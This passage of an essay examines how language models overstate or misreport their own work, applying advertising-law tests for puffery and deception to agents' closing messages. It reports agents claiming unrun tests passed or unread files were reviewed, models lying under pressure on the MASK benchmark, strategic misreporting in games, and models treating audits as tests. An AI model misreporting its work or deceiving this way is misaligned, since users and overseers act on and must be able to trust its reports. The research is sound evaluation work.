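# Exaggeration and deception in what language models say about themselves

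## What language models report about themselves

A language model is a computer program that learns to write from a very large body of text. Some of what it writes is about itself, such as what it has just done, how sure it is of an answer, what it can do, what it has access to, and what it is. These statements are self-reports. When models mainly answered questions, self-reports mattered less because readers could judge the answers themselves. Now people often leave a model to do a long task and then read its account of the work, which often overstates what happened. Courts and regulators have long used tests to tell sellers' harmless boasting from deception. The question is whether those tests can also sort the overstatements of language models, and whether doing so improves measurement and training.

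Take a developer who asks a model to review 40 files of code before a release. The model opens 24 of them, runs no tests, and closes with this message:

> Happy to help! I did a thorough review. I read all 40 files. All tests pass. I'm confident this is ready to ship. I'll keep monitoring it overnight.

The message is fictional, but real models write similar ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers worked with coding models. One closing message contains the same sentence, "All tests pass," although the model had only read files and run text searches over the test files, and never ran the tests. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models file reviews much like the one above. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the model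 left at least one file unread. In about four-fifths of those incomplete runs, the model's closing message either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files. They designed the reviews to be demanding, so the rates do not apply to everything people ask of these systems.

### Agents and the record they leave

The model in the example is working as an agent, meaning that software around it lets it act as well as write. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this software the harness. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to open a file, run a command or search a database. The harness carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing its next request. This continues until the model writes a closing message instead of another request. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the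 median agent took 59 actions.

The transcript is the complete log of such a run, including every tool call, every result and everything the model wrote along the way. The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, a travel agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", and the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Someone can check a self-report against the record, which consists of the tool calls, the files, the test results and the final state of the system. This check is useful because the model writes its closing message, while the harness logs the tool calls as they happen. In the earlier example, the record contains 24 opened files and no command that runs a test.

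Few people have time to compare thousands of transcripts with their closing messages, so researchers leave much of this work to a judge model, a language model that scores another model's output against written rules. Judge models make mistakes, sometimes in one direction more than the other. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36% of them, while their judge model had found support for 67%. They drew no conclusions from its verdicts. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge model a narrower task. A program used the tool calls to list the files the agent had seen, and the judge model then compared the agent's message with that list.

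Training probably influences how these messages read. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common sources of reward. People can compare outputs, with training favouring the ones they prefer, or an automatic check can test, for example, whether the code passes its tests. Often a single reward covers the whole run, including the closing message. If the grader sees little beyond that message and rates a confident account above a frank one, training makes confident accounts more likely, whether or not the model did the work they describe. Smyth and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of what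 they observed, but they did not test it.

### Courtesy, actions, confidence, abilities and promises

"Happy to help!" is worded as a report of a feeling, but people generally use and understand it as a courtesy. Even strict proposals for honesty in models tend to allow such phrases. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes a suggested rule that a model should by default never say anything untrue, with an exception for "statements generally understood to be pleasantries".

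The next three sentences of the message are claims about work. "I read all 40 files" is specific enough for the record to confirm or contradict. "I did a thorough review" is much harder to check, because nobody has fixed how much reading makes a review thorough. "All tests pass" describes the state of the software rather than an action, so a reader has to infer that somebody ran the tests. Of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from closing messages, 62.7% reported an action, 32.0% reported a result like this one, and nearly all the rest were statements that the agent had *not* done something. They point out that results are the claims a reader most needs to check and the hardest to confirm directly from a log of actions.

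"I'm confident this is ready to ship" is an example of verbal confidence, which is certainty expressed in words. No line in the transcript can contradict it the way a list of opened files can contradict a claim about how many files the model opened. The test for confidence is calibration, the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. Measuring it takes many statements. Calibration can be very poor. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), models from four families reported higher confidence in their fabrications than in their correct answers.

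The closing sentence, "I'll keep monitoring it overnight", is a promise, but it also implies a claim about ability, because the agent can only monitor the software if the harness keeps it running after the conversation ends. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a method for auditing AI systems, lists actions, access, capabilities, memory, identity, status and prior work as things a system can misrepresent about itself. Promises are harder to classify, because what they describe hasn't happened yet. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had announced, and that how far an agent strayed from its plan was unrelated to whether the developer later had to change its code. Changing a plan during the work is usually fine, but breaking a promise to monitor software overnight may be more serious, because the owner might otherwise have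 arranged for someone else to do it.

### Why one label will not do

In ordinary language, to lie is to say something one believes is false, intending the listener to believe it. To mislead is to leave the listener with a false belief, which a speaker can do by accident or by saying only true things. To exaggerate is to describe something as more than it is, and whether this deceives anyone depends on how the listener interprets it. An honest error is a false statement made by someone who believes it.

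The categories overlap, and an honest error can mislead as much as a lie. Developers' own standards prohibit more than lying. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, also rules out false impressions created by technically true statements or selective emphasis. Its honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, meaning statements the model puts forward as true in its own voice, so they don't cover a persuasive essay that a user has asked for.

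Calling an inflated phrase in a self-report a lie requires knowing what the model believed and what it was trying to bring about, and a transcript seldom shows either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say of the unsupported claims they examined that the agent may well have believed it had reached the state it described. That is less of an excuse than it would be for a mistake about the outside world because, as Smyth and colleagues observe, the evidence against a false claim about the agent's own work is already in the text the agent has in front of it. Treating every inflated phrase as a lie would also count harmless ones. An agent that writes "Happy to help!" and then describes its work accurately would score as badly on that sentence as an agent that invents a test result, and a developer who trained against the score would partly be training the model out of good manners. Treating every omission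 as a lie would not work either. Closing messages in the recorded sessions referred to about one action in eleven, and a message that covered all of them would be as long as the log, so someone has to decide which omissions a reader would want to know about.

People act on what models say about their work, which is the problem with the opposite policy of excusing the whole message as style, on the view that everyone knows models are chatty. A developer who reads that the tests pass has a reason not to run them. Smyth and colleagues hid defects in the files they gave models to review. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that had seen some part of every file. A user who believed the false claim would have had no reason to look for the missed defects.

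The harm this does in everyday work is less clear. Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes, and its share grew over time even as the overall rate of episodes fell. About nine in ten of all the episodes took up the developer's effort and reduced their trust but left the software undamaged. This is a weak argument for leniency, because the method finds only cases that a developer noticed and complained about. It misses false reports that nobody caught, and damage seems most likely to go unrepaired in those cases.

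The greeting, the file count and the promise all have the same cheerful tone, so tone does not help a reader tell them apart. A reader who learns to discount cheerful sentences will discount the accurate reports too.

### Four questions from commercial law

Sellers pose a similar problem. A shop may call its coffee the best in the world, and the law treats this as puffery, boasting so vague or so obviously exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it; the same shop may not call the coffee organic if it isn't. The proposal is to handle self-reports in the same manner, sentence by sentence, with four questions:

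1. Is the statement specific enough for evidence to show it true or false?
2. What would a reasonable listener, a typical member of its audience acting sensibly in the circumstances, believe on reading it?
3. Is that belief false?
4. Does the belief matter to what the listener decides?

The travel agent example shows how these questions work. "Your flight has been booked" is specific. A sensible traveller concludes that a seat is waiting, which can be checked in the airline's database. The belief matters because the traveller then stops looking for flights. "I found you a great flight" is vaguer, and no database could refute "great". Yet the traveller might still conclude that the agent had compared several flights. If it had looked at only one, the second and third questions would reveal a problem that the first did not. A vague statement therefore does not pass automatically, because it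 also has to be judged by the beliefs it creates.

None of the four depends on what the model intended. Some evaluators have already taken this approach without drawing on advertising law. Fogliato and colleagues define deception in their audit by what the system conveyed, what the evidence supports and whether correcting the statement would change the user's understanding, reliance or decision. They leave out intent because no one can establish it from a transcript alone.

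This is an analogy from commercial law, but a model is not a seller and its closing message is not an advertisement. Buyers expect sellers to exaggerate the merits of their goods, whereas someone who has delegated a job generally expects an accurate account of it, so a model may have less room for harmless boasting. The four questions classify statements and do not determine whether a company is legally liable for what its model writes. Regulators have begun to apply deception law to the companies themselves. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comment on a proposed policy statement about companies that distort their systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. The proposal concerns companies' conduct and does not settle how to interpret a model's statement such as "I did a thorough review".

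The book chapter *On Puffery* disputes the courts' reason for excusing puffery, which is that buyers pay no attention to it. The chapter argues that it is the courts who aren't paying attention, since they neither require nor allow evidence of how buyers react. People who study language models are free to collect such evidence by showing users a closing message and asking what they took it to mean.

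## How the law separates sales talk from deception

The puffery rule began in face-to-face sales. In nineteenth-century cases between one buyer and one seller, courts would not let the buyer sue for fraud over a statement he could easily have checked. A buyer with the horse in front of him, for example, was expected to inspect it. Courts did allow a claim when the buyer had no way to check.

Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet retells this history in *On Puffery*, drawing on Ivan Preston, whose work is the starting point for most modern study of the doctrine. Preston argues that judges gradually replaced this rule, which depended on what a buyer could verify, with one that assumes buyers treat certain boasts as meaningless and ignore them from the outset. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a man who takes such talk seriously "suffers from his own credulity", and a standard treatise on torts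 describes the seller's privilege as one "to lie his head off, so long as he says nothing specific". Preston considers the change a mistake because it has no basis in the older fraud cases. He also thinks it suits modern advertising badly, because people now receive far more factual claims than they could investigate.

### What the FTC counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act makes deceptive practices unlawful, but until 1983 no single document explained how the agency interpreted this. The FTC (1983) then drew its past cases together in a letter to Congress, over the dissent of two commissioners. The FTC considers a representation, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does about the product.

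The first element is that the message is likely to mislead, so the FTC does not have to find a customer who believed something false. The meaning of an express claim is clear from its words. For an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement, including which phrases stand next to each other. On the Listerine mouthwash label, "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" appeared immediately before a line mentioning colds and sore throats, and the FTC found that this placement implied that Listerine could prevent or cure colds because it kills germs. Where the implied meaning is less clear, the FTC asks for outside evidence such as a survey. An omission can also mislead if buyers will draw a false conclusion from the rest of the message without the missing fact, but the FTC does not condemn every omission of useful information.

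The reasonable consumer standard protects sellers from liability for unreasonable readings of their words. In a 1963 case the FTC remarked that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and that a baker does not deceive anyone by selling it under that name. But a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it, and a seller whose words have two reasonable meanings is liable if either is false.

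The FTC relies heavily on presumptions to decide whether a claim is material. It presumes that express claims matter to buyers, on the theory that a business would not otherwise pay to make them. It presumes the same of claims about a product's safety, cost or central characteristics. Some implied claims get no such presumption, and the agency promised to take special care with those.

Puffery falls under the second element. The FTC generally does not pursue "obviously exaggerated or puffing representations" that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, or subjective claims about things like taste and smell. But exaggerated wording can still be deceptive in context. One company advertised a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC accepted that people use "miracle" loosely, but ruled against the company because the phrase appeared among other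 grossly exaggerated claims and would make buyers more likely to believe that the antenna was superior to other types.

The letter retains a little of the old inspection rule. The FTC looks closely before bringing a case over a product that is cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little to gain by misleading them.

None of the three elements requires intent. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, criticizes much of the agency's July 2026 proposal on AI systems but accepts as settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability for deception. But a person suing for fraud under common law, the body of rules that judges have built up case by case, generally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

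In practice the two regimes are closer than this suggests. *The Best Puffery Article Ever* (Hoffman, 2006) notes that authorities on false advertising also consider the speaker's state of mind when assessing a puffery defence. The FTC will not excuse a statement as puffery if it was made to deceive. It presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it, and that a claim is material if the seller knew it was false. Bad intent can therefore count against a seller, but its absence is no defence. This rule suits language models because a transcript seldom shows their intentions.

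European Union legislation draws a similar distinction. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits practices likely to deceive average consumers and lead them to make a decision about a transaction that they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and a practice can deceive this person even if every statement in it is correct. The directive expressly preserves the common and legitimate practice of making exaggerated statements, or statements not meant to be taken literally. The American allowance for puffery grew out of agency practice and court decisions instead. Under both systems, someone must still decide which statements a sensible person would take literally.

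### Pizza Hut v. Papa John's

In the United States, a company can also sue a competitor for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. *Pizza Hut, Inc. v. Papa John's International, Inc.* (2000) is a useful example because the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied almost every stage of the doctrine to the same four words.

Papa John's adopted the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." in 1995. Two years later, Pizza Hut ran national advertisements daring anyone to find a "better pizza". Papa John's responded with advertisements about taste tests and then about ingredients. It said that it made its sauce from fresh, vine-ripened tomatoes, while competitors used remanufactured paste. It also said that it made its dough with filtered water and gave the yeast several days to work, while the biggest chain used tap water and others used frozen or same-day dough. The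 slogan appeared at or near the end of each advertisement. Pizza Hut sued in 1998. A jury found the slogan and the sauce and dough claims misleading, and the trial court banned the slogan and awarded Pizza Hut $467,619.75.

The appeals court first considered the slogan on its own. A statement can support a Lanham Act claim only if it is one of fact, which the court described, in a phrase from an earlier case, as a "specific and measurable claim". The judges then identified two forms of puffery. One is an exaggerated, blustering boast on which no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying. The other is a general claim of superiority so vague that it amounts to mere opinion. A claim can be one form of puffery without being the other. *On Puffery* gives the example "the cheapest prices in the universe", which has a clear meaning but is too extravagant to believe. "Better pizza" is believable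 but has no definite content. The court found nothing measurable in the slogan, because what makes one ingredient better than another is a matter of taste, and combining two opinions does not turn them into a statement of fact.

The court then considered the slogan in context. It concluded that a reasonable consumer who saw the slogan at the end of an advertisement about tomatoes and water would think the pizza was better *because* of the fresh-pack tomatoes, the filtered water and the fresh dough. Papa John's had, in the court's words, "given definition to the word 'better'". That definition was misleading, even though Pizza Hut conceded every underlying fact about who used which tomatoes and which water. The evidence allowed the jury to find that these differences in method produced no measurable difference in the sauce or the dough, which left the suggestion of a better pizza unsupported.

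Pizza Hut lost anyway. Had the advertisements been literally false, the court would have assumed that they misled buyers. Since they were only misleading, Pizza Hut had to show that the message tended to affect what people bought, and its evidence fell apart piece by piece:

- The trial judge had excluded a survey about the slogan on pizza boxes.
- Two other surveys concerned the taste-test advertisements, which the jury had not found deceptive.
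- A tracking study by Papa John's found that 48% of respondents thought it had better ingredients than other national chains. It did not separate people who had learned this from the advertisements from people who had eaten the pizza.
- Papa John's executives allegedly wanted to create that perception, but their wishes did not show that customers relied on it.

The code review from the previous section partly resembles the pizza case. On its own, "I did a thorough review" is vague, like "Better Pizza". When the next sentence is "I read all 40 files", the reader takes "thorough" to mean that the model read every file, which the record can contradict. The specific sentence is also literally false here, so this case is easier than the pizza case. A closer parallel would be a model that wrote, "I did a thorough review and checked 24 files line by line." If it had checked those 24 files, each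 detail would be accurate, but a reader could still believe that the other 16 did not need checking. As in the Pizza Hut case, it would take evidence to show whether that belief affected what the reader did.

### How specific a claim has to be

The FTC recently challenged a numerical claim about an AI product. Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of text. It advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate and, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), made this claim for all types of text from generative AI programs. The FTC's complaint of April 2025 alleged that the tool was only 53 percent accurate in independent testing on general-purpose content, and that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Workado settled, so no court tested these allegations. The FTC's final order bars the company from making claims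 about the effectiveness of such tools unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them.

If Workado had called its detector "remarkably perceptive", there would probably have been no case. "Highly accurate" would have been harder to classify, since a buyer might reasonably take it to mean at least much better than guessing. "98 percent" is ambiguous only about the kind of text it covers, and somebody with a set of sample documents can test it in an afternoon.

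The number also implies that somebody measured it. The FTC reasons that most advertisements making objective claims imply that the advertiser has grounds for them, so a buyer who relies on a groundless claim is acting under a false impression. A claim can therefore be deceptive even if it later turns out to be true. The same reasoning applies to a model's self-reports. If a model writes "All tests pass" without running any, and the tests would have passed, the sentence is true but misleads the reader about the basis for it. An evaluator who compared the sentence only with the final state of the software would mark it correct.

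A claim can be specific without containing a number. For example, whether a company offers the service it describes is a factual matter. In August 2026, the FTC finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over charges that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered "Active Listening" marketing service (FTC, 2026).

A claim can include a number and still not be actionable. In *Raab v. General Physics Corp.* (1993), a securities case that Hoffman discusses, a company had predicted annual growth of 10% to 30% over the next several years. Investors alleged that the prediction was intentionally false, but the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that it was immaterial puffery as a matter of law. Hoffman finds that courts are generally much more tolerant of optimism about the future than of optimism about the present. By that distinction,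 a model's report on what it has done is less protected than its promise to monitor something overnight, which is partly a claim about the future.

The vaguest claims are the slogans AI companies use for their own products, such as "Like an expert in your pocket" and "Meet your thinking partner". Sayyed classes these as puffery, unlike claims that a system replaces a lawyer or detects weapons, which are subject to ordinary deception analysis. He argues that if the FTC believes consumers hear a specific promise in a slogan, it should produce surveys or testimony for each company and each statement. Sayyed is arguing for a narrower proposal, and an agency with wider ambitions would no doubt read the slogans less generously. His examples of what regulators can properly verify include whether a system kept to a limit the company had announced, used the sources it named or left out data it had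 promised not to use. An agent's closing message usually contains many statements of this kind.

### Whether buyers really ignore puffery

Hoffman argues that rulings on puffery are hard to reconcile because courts usually judge the words alone. Courts have held that a motor-oil company's promise of "longer engine life and better engine protection" was not puffery, and that calling yogurt "nature's perfect food" was a claim that could be disproved. But they have treated as puffery a company's claim to make "the world's best aspirin", which "works wonders", and a weight-loss pill's slogan, "Lose Weight Fast". One court also accepted the puffery defence for a revolver advertised as the gun that won the west, reasoning that an inanimate object cannot literally win anything.

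Hoffman thinks courts fairly consistently aim to protect people from purchases based on false facts, but are badly placed to do so because they underestimate how often people rely on hyperbole and how much factual content it carries. His opening example is a student who chose a law school partly because its dean had promised "friendly interaction" between students and professors. One professor bombarded him with questions and ended with a violent outburst. The school later dismissed him over his grades. He sued for fraud, and a jury that had heard the evidence about this particular buyer found for him. An appeals court reversed the verdict based on a generalisation about buyers, that everyone expects sellers to praise what they sell.

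In *On Puffery*, Tushnet adds evidence from the FTC's own conduct that puffery affects what people buy. In 1977 the agency ordered the sugar company C&H not to call its sugar superior to other granulated sugars without substantiation. In 1995 C&H asked for permission to use lines such as "C&H tastes best", complaining that rivals could make similar boasts and it could not. The FTC agreed. If C&H needed puffery to compete, then puffery must have been influencing buyers. The agency's endorsement rules also support this conclusion. Someone paid to praise a dress on social media must disclose the payment even if she says only that the dress is cool, a requirement that would make little sense if buyers ignored such opinions.

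These examples show influence more clearly than deception. A cheerful slogan may catch a shopper's attention or make a brand pleasant to think about without giving her a false belief about sugar. Tushnet allows for this. She would keep a puffery rule but base it instead on the difficulty of proving certain claims true or false in court, which judges are well qualified to assess. Exaggeration alone would no longer excuse a claim. If an insurer advertised that it would save customers a million dollars, a court would ask whether a substantial number of them expected a sizeable saving, and whether that expectation was false. Vagueness would not automatically excuse a claim either, since people may read specific things into a vague word, as the FTC found when it studied what consumers understood by "green".

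Two television cases that Tushnet discusses are especially relevant to technical self-reports. In a 2008 case about a Mitsubishi set labelled "1080p", a court reasoned that the term was puffery to the buyer because it meant something only to engineers and he had simply wanted a top-of-the-line television. A year later Sony tried the same defence for sets that could not display a 1080p signal, and the court pointed out that Sony had put the term on a specification sheet addressed to consumers. Tushnet considers the earlier reasoning a mistake. Patients rely on prescriptions without knowing how the drugs work. Similarly, a small-business owner who reads "all integration tests pass" may not know what an integration test is, but she understands that somebody checked the software and that it passed. If nobody checked it, her ignorance of the term should not excuse the false claim.

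Hoffman proposes shifting the burden of proof. Sellers would then have to factor the false facts their boasts imply into their expected legal costs, which would discourage some boasts and give courts evidence about the rest.

### The cost of policing every boast

Courts have defended the exemption on practical grounds as well as on the idea that buyers ignore puffery. In an earlier decision that it quoted in the pizza case, the Fifth Circuit warned that if every statement by an advertiser counted as a statement of fact, the industry "would have to be liquidated in short order". The court in *Raab* argued similarly that predictions of growth nearly always look wrong in hindsight, so liability for them would make a lawsuit "almost a certainty", companies would stop discussing their prospects, and investors would lose the information. Hoffman notes that this argument is hard to reconcile with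 the court's other reason, that no reasonable investor relies on such predictions. If investors ignore the predictions, they lose nothing when companies stop making them.

The argument about cost still holds despite that objection if a court drops the claim that nobody listens to sales talk. A vague standard is expensive because sellers cannot tell in advance which adjectives will get them sued, competitors have an incentive to sue over all of them, and each dispute may need its own survey. Tushnet (2026), a critic of false advertising, grants in *Misleading Advertising as a Matter of Unfair Competition Law* that punishing every instance of it may cost more than it is worth. On this view, the exemption rations courts' time and leaves some buyers deceived as a result.

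### Using the questions without the exemption

Little of that argument for keeping cases out of court applies to evaluating language models. A researcher who records that the claim "I did a thorough review" misled readers does not expose anyone to damages or encourage a rival to sue. The researcher can survey users once about a doubtful phrase, apply the answer to thousands of similar messages, and revise the standard later if it proves wrong. Mistakes still matter, particularly when a developer trains on the scores, but the developer can measure their effects and adjust.

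The original inspection rule also gives models little protection. A user could in principle count the opened files in the log, as the buyer of a horse could examine its teeth, but the log may be long and technical, and the user handed over the work partly to avoid following it step by step. Checking is easy only when the harness shows the evidence in a form the user can read at a glance, such as a list of opened files beside the message. The rule then has some force, because a user who sees "24 of 40 files opened" next to the word "thorough" is much less likely to be misled.

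The FTC's presumptions work well as defaults for evaluating what models say about their work. An evaluator can presume that a specific claim about the work matters to the person who asked for it, and require more evidence that an implied claim does. A model should have a basis for a claim when it makes it, whether or not the claim later turns out to be true. The evaluator can treat vague praise leniently unless the surrounding sentences or evidence from readers give reason not to. Suppose a model leaves 16 of 40 files unread and calls its work "thorough". The word would pass if the message also listed the unread files, but fail if the message claimed that the model had read all 40.

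## Checking a statement against the record, the model's beliefs and its intent

An evaluator who calls a self-report deceptive may mean that it contradicts the record, that it contradicts what the model believes, or that the model made it to mislead. Each of these claims needs different evidence. In the code-review example, the tool calls alone show that "I read all 40 files" contradicts the record. To show that the statement contradicts what the model believes, the evaluator must also show that the model had the true number available and in some sense accepted it. To show intent, she has to explain what the model was trying to achieve with the false number.

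### What the record can show

Checking a statement against the record is easiest when the record is a single choice. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple two-player games. In the basic version, a model picked option A or B and then wrote a free-form message to the other player, who had not yet moved. A model that had picked A might write that it had picked B. All 18 models misreported their own choice in at least some conditions without being told to deceive.

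In real work, the evidence takes longer to find. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating. The model's accounts of its solutions read as honest, so peralice suspected that the grader was faulty. But the code turned out to use different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

An agent may contradict the record in good faith, for example because the harness dropped early results from a long session or reported a failed command as a success. Checking statements against the record also misses deception that uses true statements. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which personal agents divided up work for four employees. Two of the employees had privately refused to work with a colleague called Bob, and the other agents pressed for reasons. Of 135 agents that acted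 on the refusal, all running on models with publicly available weights, 107 gave misleading explanations. Some claimed that their employee suited a task when private messages showed she was unprepared for it, and checking those messages would reveal the falsehood. Others cited a true consideration as if it were the real reason, so checking the facts they cited would not reveal the deception.

### Beliefs and the MASK benchmark

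The best-known attempt to measure belief comes from Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*. They wanted to separate honesty from accuracy, since a model that knows more will score better on a test of facts without being any more honest. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a yes-or-no or numerical answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test then has three steps:

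1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. It might, for instance, cast the model as a press officer whose employer needs a different poverty figure.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition without the pressure. The model answers the direct question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, two related questions as well. Consistent answers count as a belief.
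3. A judge model extracts the answer from each response, and a program compares them. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the example counts as a lie.

A model that dodges the question, or has no consistent belief, does not count as lying. The automatic labels agreed with human labels in 86.4% of a 150-example sample. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers with the pressure removed, and its admissions matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

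In the original results, the ten models in the paper's main comparison had lying rates ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Newer scores are much better. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, whose charts *Honesty & Hallucinations* reproduces, gave MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. In August, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gave a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. Those two rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's because they come from a modified test that does not count obvious role-play as lying. Progress has been uneven. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models and more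 willing to assert known falsehoods when a system prompt asked for them.

Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard defines the honesty score as the share of examples on which the model does not lie, so evasions and missing beliefs, which make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, raise the score. By that measure Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored 73.4% in the original study, where no model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models may also recognise the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's judge found that the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. That audit was not MASK, but a prompt that pushes a model to misstate a well-known fact seems at least as easy to recognise as a test.

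### Why MASK transfers poorly to reports of work

A model's belief about the poverty rate comes from training and is available in every conversation, so an evaluator can ask about it in a new one. That doesn't work for checking whether an agent ran the tests, because the model only has that information in the session where it did the work. If the evaluator asks in that session, the model can already see its own closing message and may repeat what it said there.

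In 27% of the examples behind the MASK leaderboard, the prompt supplies the relevant facts, and Scale Labs skips the belief questions and compares the model's statement with those facts directly. This is sensible, but it checks the statement against the record and only assumes that the model took in what it was given. That assumption is safe for a one-page prompt but much less safe for a session with hundreds of tool results.

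The format is also a problem because it suits propositions with a number in them, such as "I read all 40 files", but not claims like "I did a thorough review". In the post announcing *The MASK Benchmark*, the team concedes that its grading marks lies of omission as evasion rather than lying, although they still manipulate what the user believes. An agent would therefore improve its score by not mentioning 16 unread files. MASK also measures what models do when something pushes them towards a falsehood, whereas coding agents overstate ordinary work without such a push.

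In 2025 xAI, which now publishes as SpaceXAI, used this gap as a defence. Its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 had a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9%, but the company argued that this raised no serious concern because people would use the model mainly for coding. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* treats the argument as an excuse. It is a poor one, because if MASK reveals little about whether a model reports honestly on its coding, the company needed a different test to find out.

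### Whether a model can lie

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as knowingly making false statements "intended to be received as true", and measures it with MASK. But MASK does not check intent. Ren and colleagues chose scenarios, such as press statements and grant proposals, in which a false answer could plausibly deceive someone, and they treat the intent as part of the scenario.

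Many people have a more basic objection to the word "lie". They argue that a liar has to know the truth and a language model knows nothing. In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison (2023) describes receiving this objection after tweeting that people had accidentally invented computers that lie. He agreed that the systems have no intentions or opinions but kept the word because new users who trusted ChatGPT's answers needed a warning they would understand at once. That is a good reason to use the word in a public warning, but a weaker reason to use it in an evaluation, whose users have to decide what to repair.

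Philosophers disagree about whether language models can hold beliefs. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) cites some who think models have the right kind of causal connection to the world to hold them, and others who think models learn only patterns in the form of language. Ren and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining a belief as a consistent answer given without pressure. They also found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so the definition at least identifies something stable.

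Taylor and Bergen borrow a functional definition of deception from research on animals, which doesn't depend on beliefs or intentions. Deception occurs when a receiver acts on a signal as if it meant something, that meaning is untrue, and the sender benefits from the receiver's action. By this definition, a harmless hoverfly deceives a bird when its wasp-like stripes keep the bird away, whether or not it intends to. For a language model, Taylor and Bergen count anything that serves the goals in its prompt as a benefit.

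One way to measure intent is to vary whether a false message could benefit the model, as Taylor and Bergen did. In one game, a player could gain only if the other lost. In a control game every outcome was worth zero, and in another the opponent moved before the message arrived, so the message could not affect the result. Models generally misreported their choices more often when doing so could help them, and those that did better on separate reasoning tests tended to misreport more. Jones and Bergen call such behaviour strategic deception, meaning that a system can produce true output but selectively produces false output when incentives favour it.

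A single transcript cannot show this kind of sensitivity, because it contains only one set of incentives. It is also unclear what goal a false closing message serves. Claiming to have read all 40 files does not help the agent review them, though it may help if the agent's effective goal is to satisfy the user. An evaluator could investigate by running the same reviews twice, telling the agent in one version that a program will check which files it opened. If the agent made far fewer false reports in that version, forgetfulness would be a poor explanation for them.

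Taraz and colleagues left intent out of their labels because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. They did use the reasoning as supporting evidence, and found agents that acknowledged facts contradicting their claims, then concluded that the claims were not false. An agent that has persuaded itself of a false claim has arguably come to believe it, so the claim might pass a belief test even though the agent's own notes contradict it.

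### Indifference to truth

A false statement may be neither an honest mistake nor a planned deception. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that preference training makes models bullshitters in this sense, because human raters reward fluent, complete answers and mark down "I don't know". Despite the title, he denies that the result is deception. He judges a model's assertions by whether it had grounds for them and makes no claim about its mind.

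DeVilling offers an argument, while Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, took measurements. Their Bullshit Index compares two quantities over many statements. One is *p*, the probability the model assigns to a statement being true, which they read from its answer to a multiple-choice question. The other is *y*, which is 1 if the model claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The index is

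BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (μ₁ − μ₀) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)) / σ.

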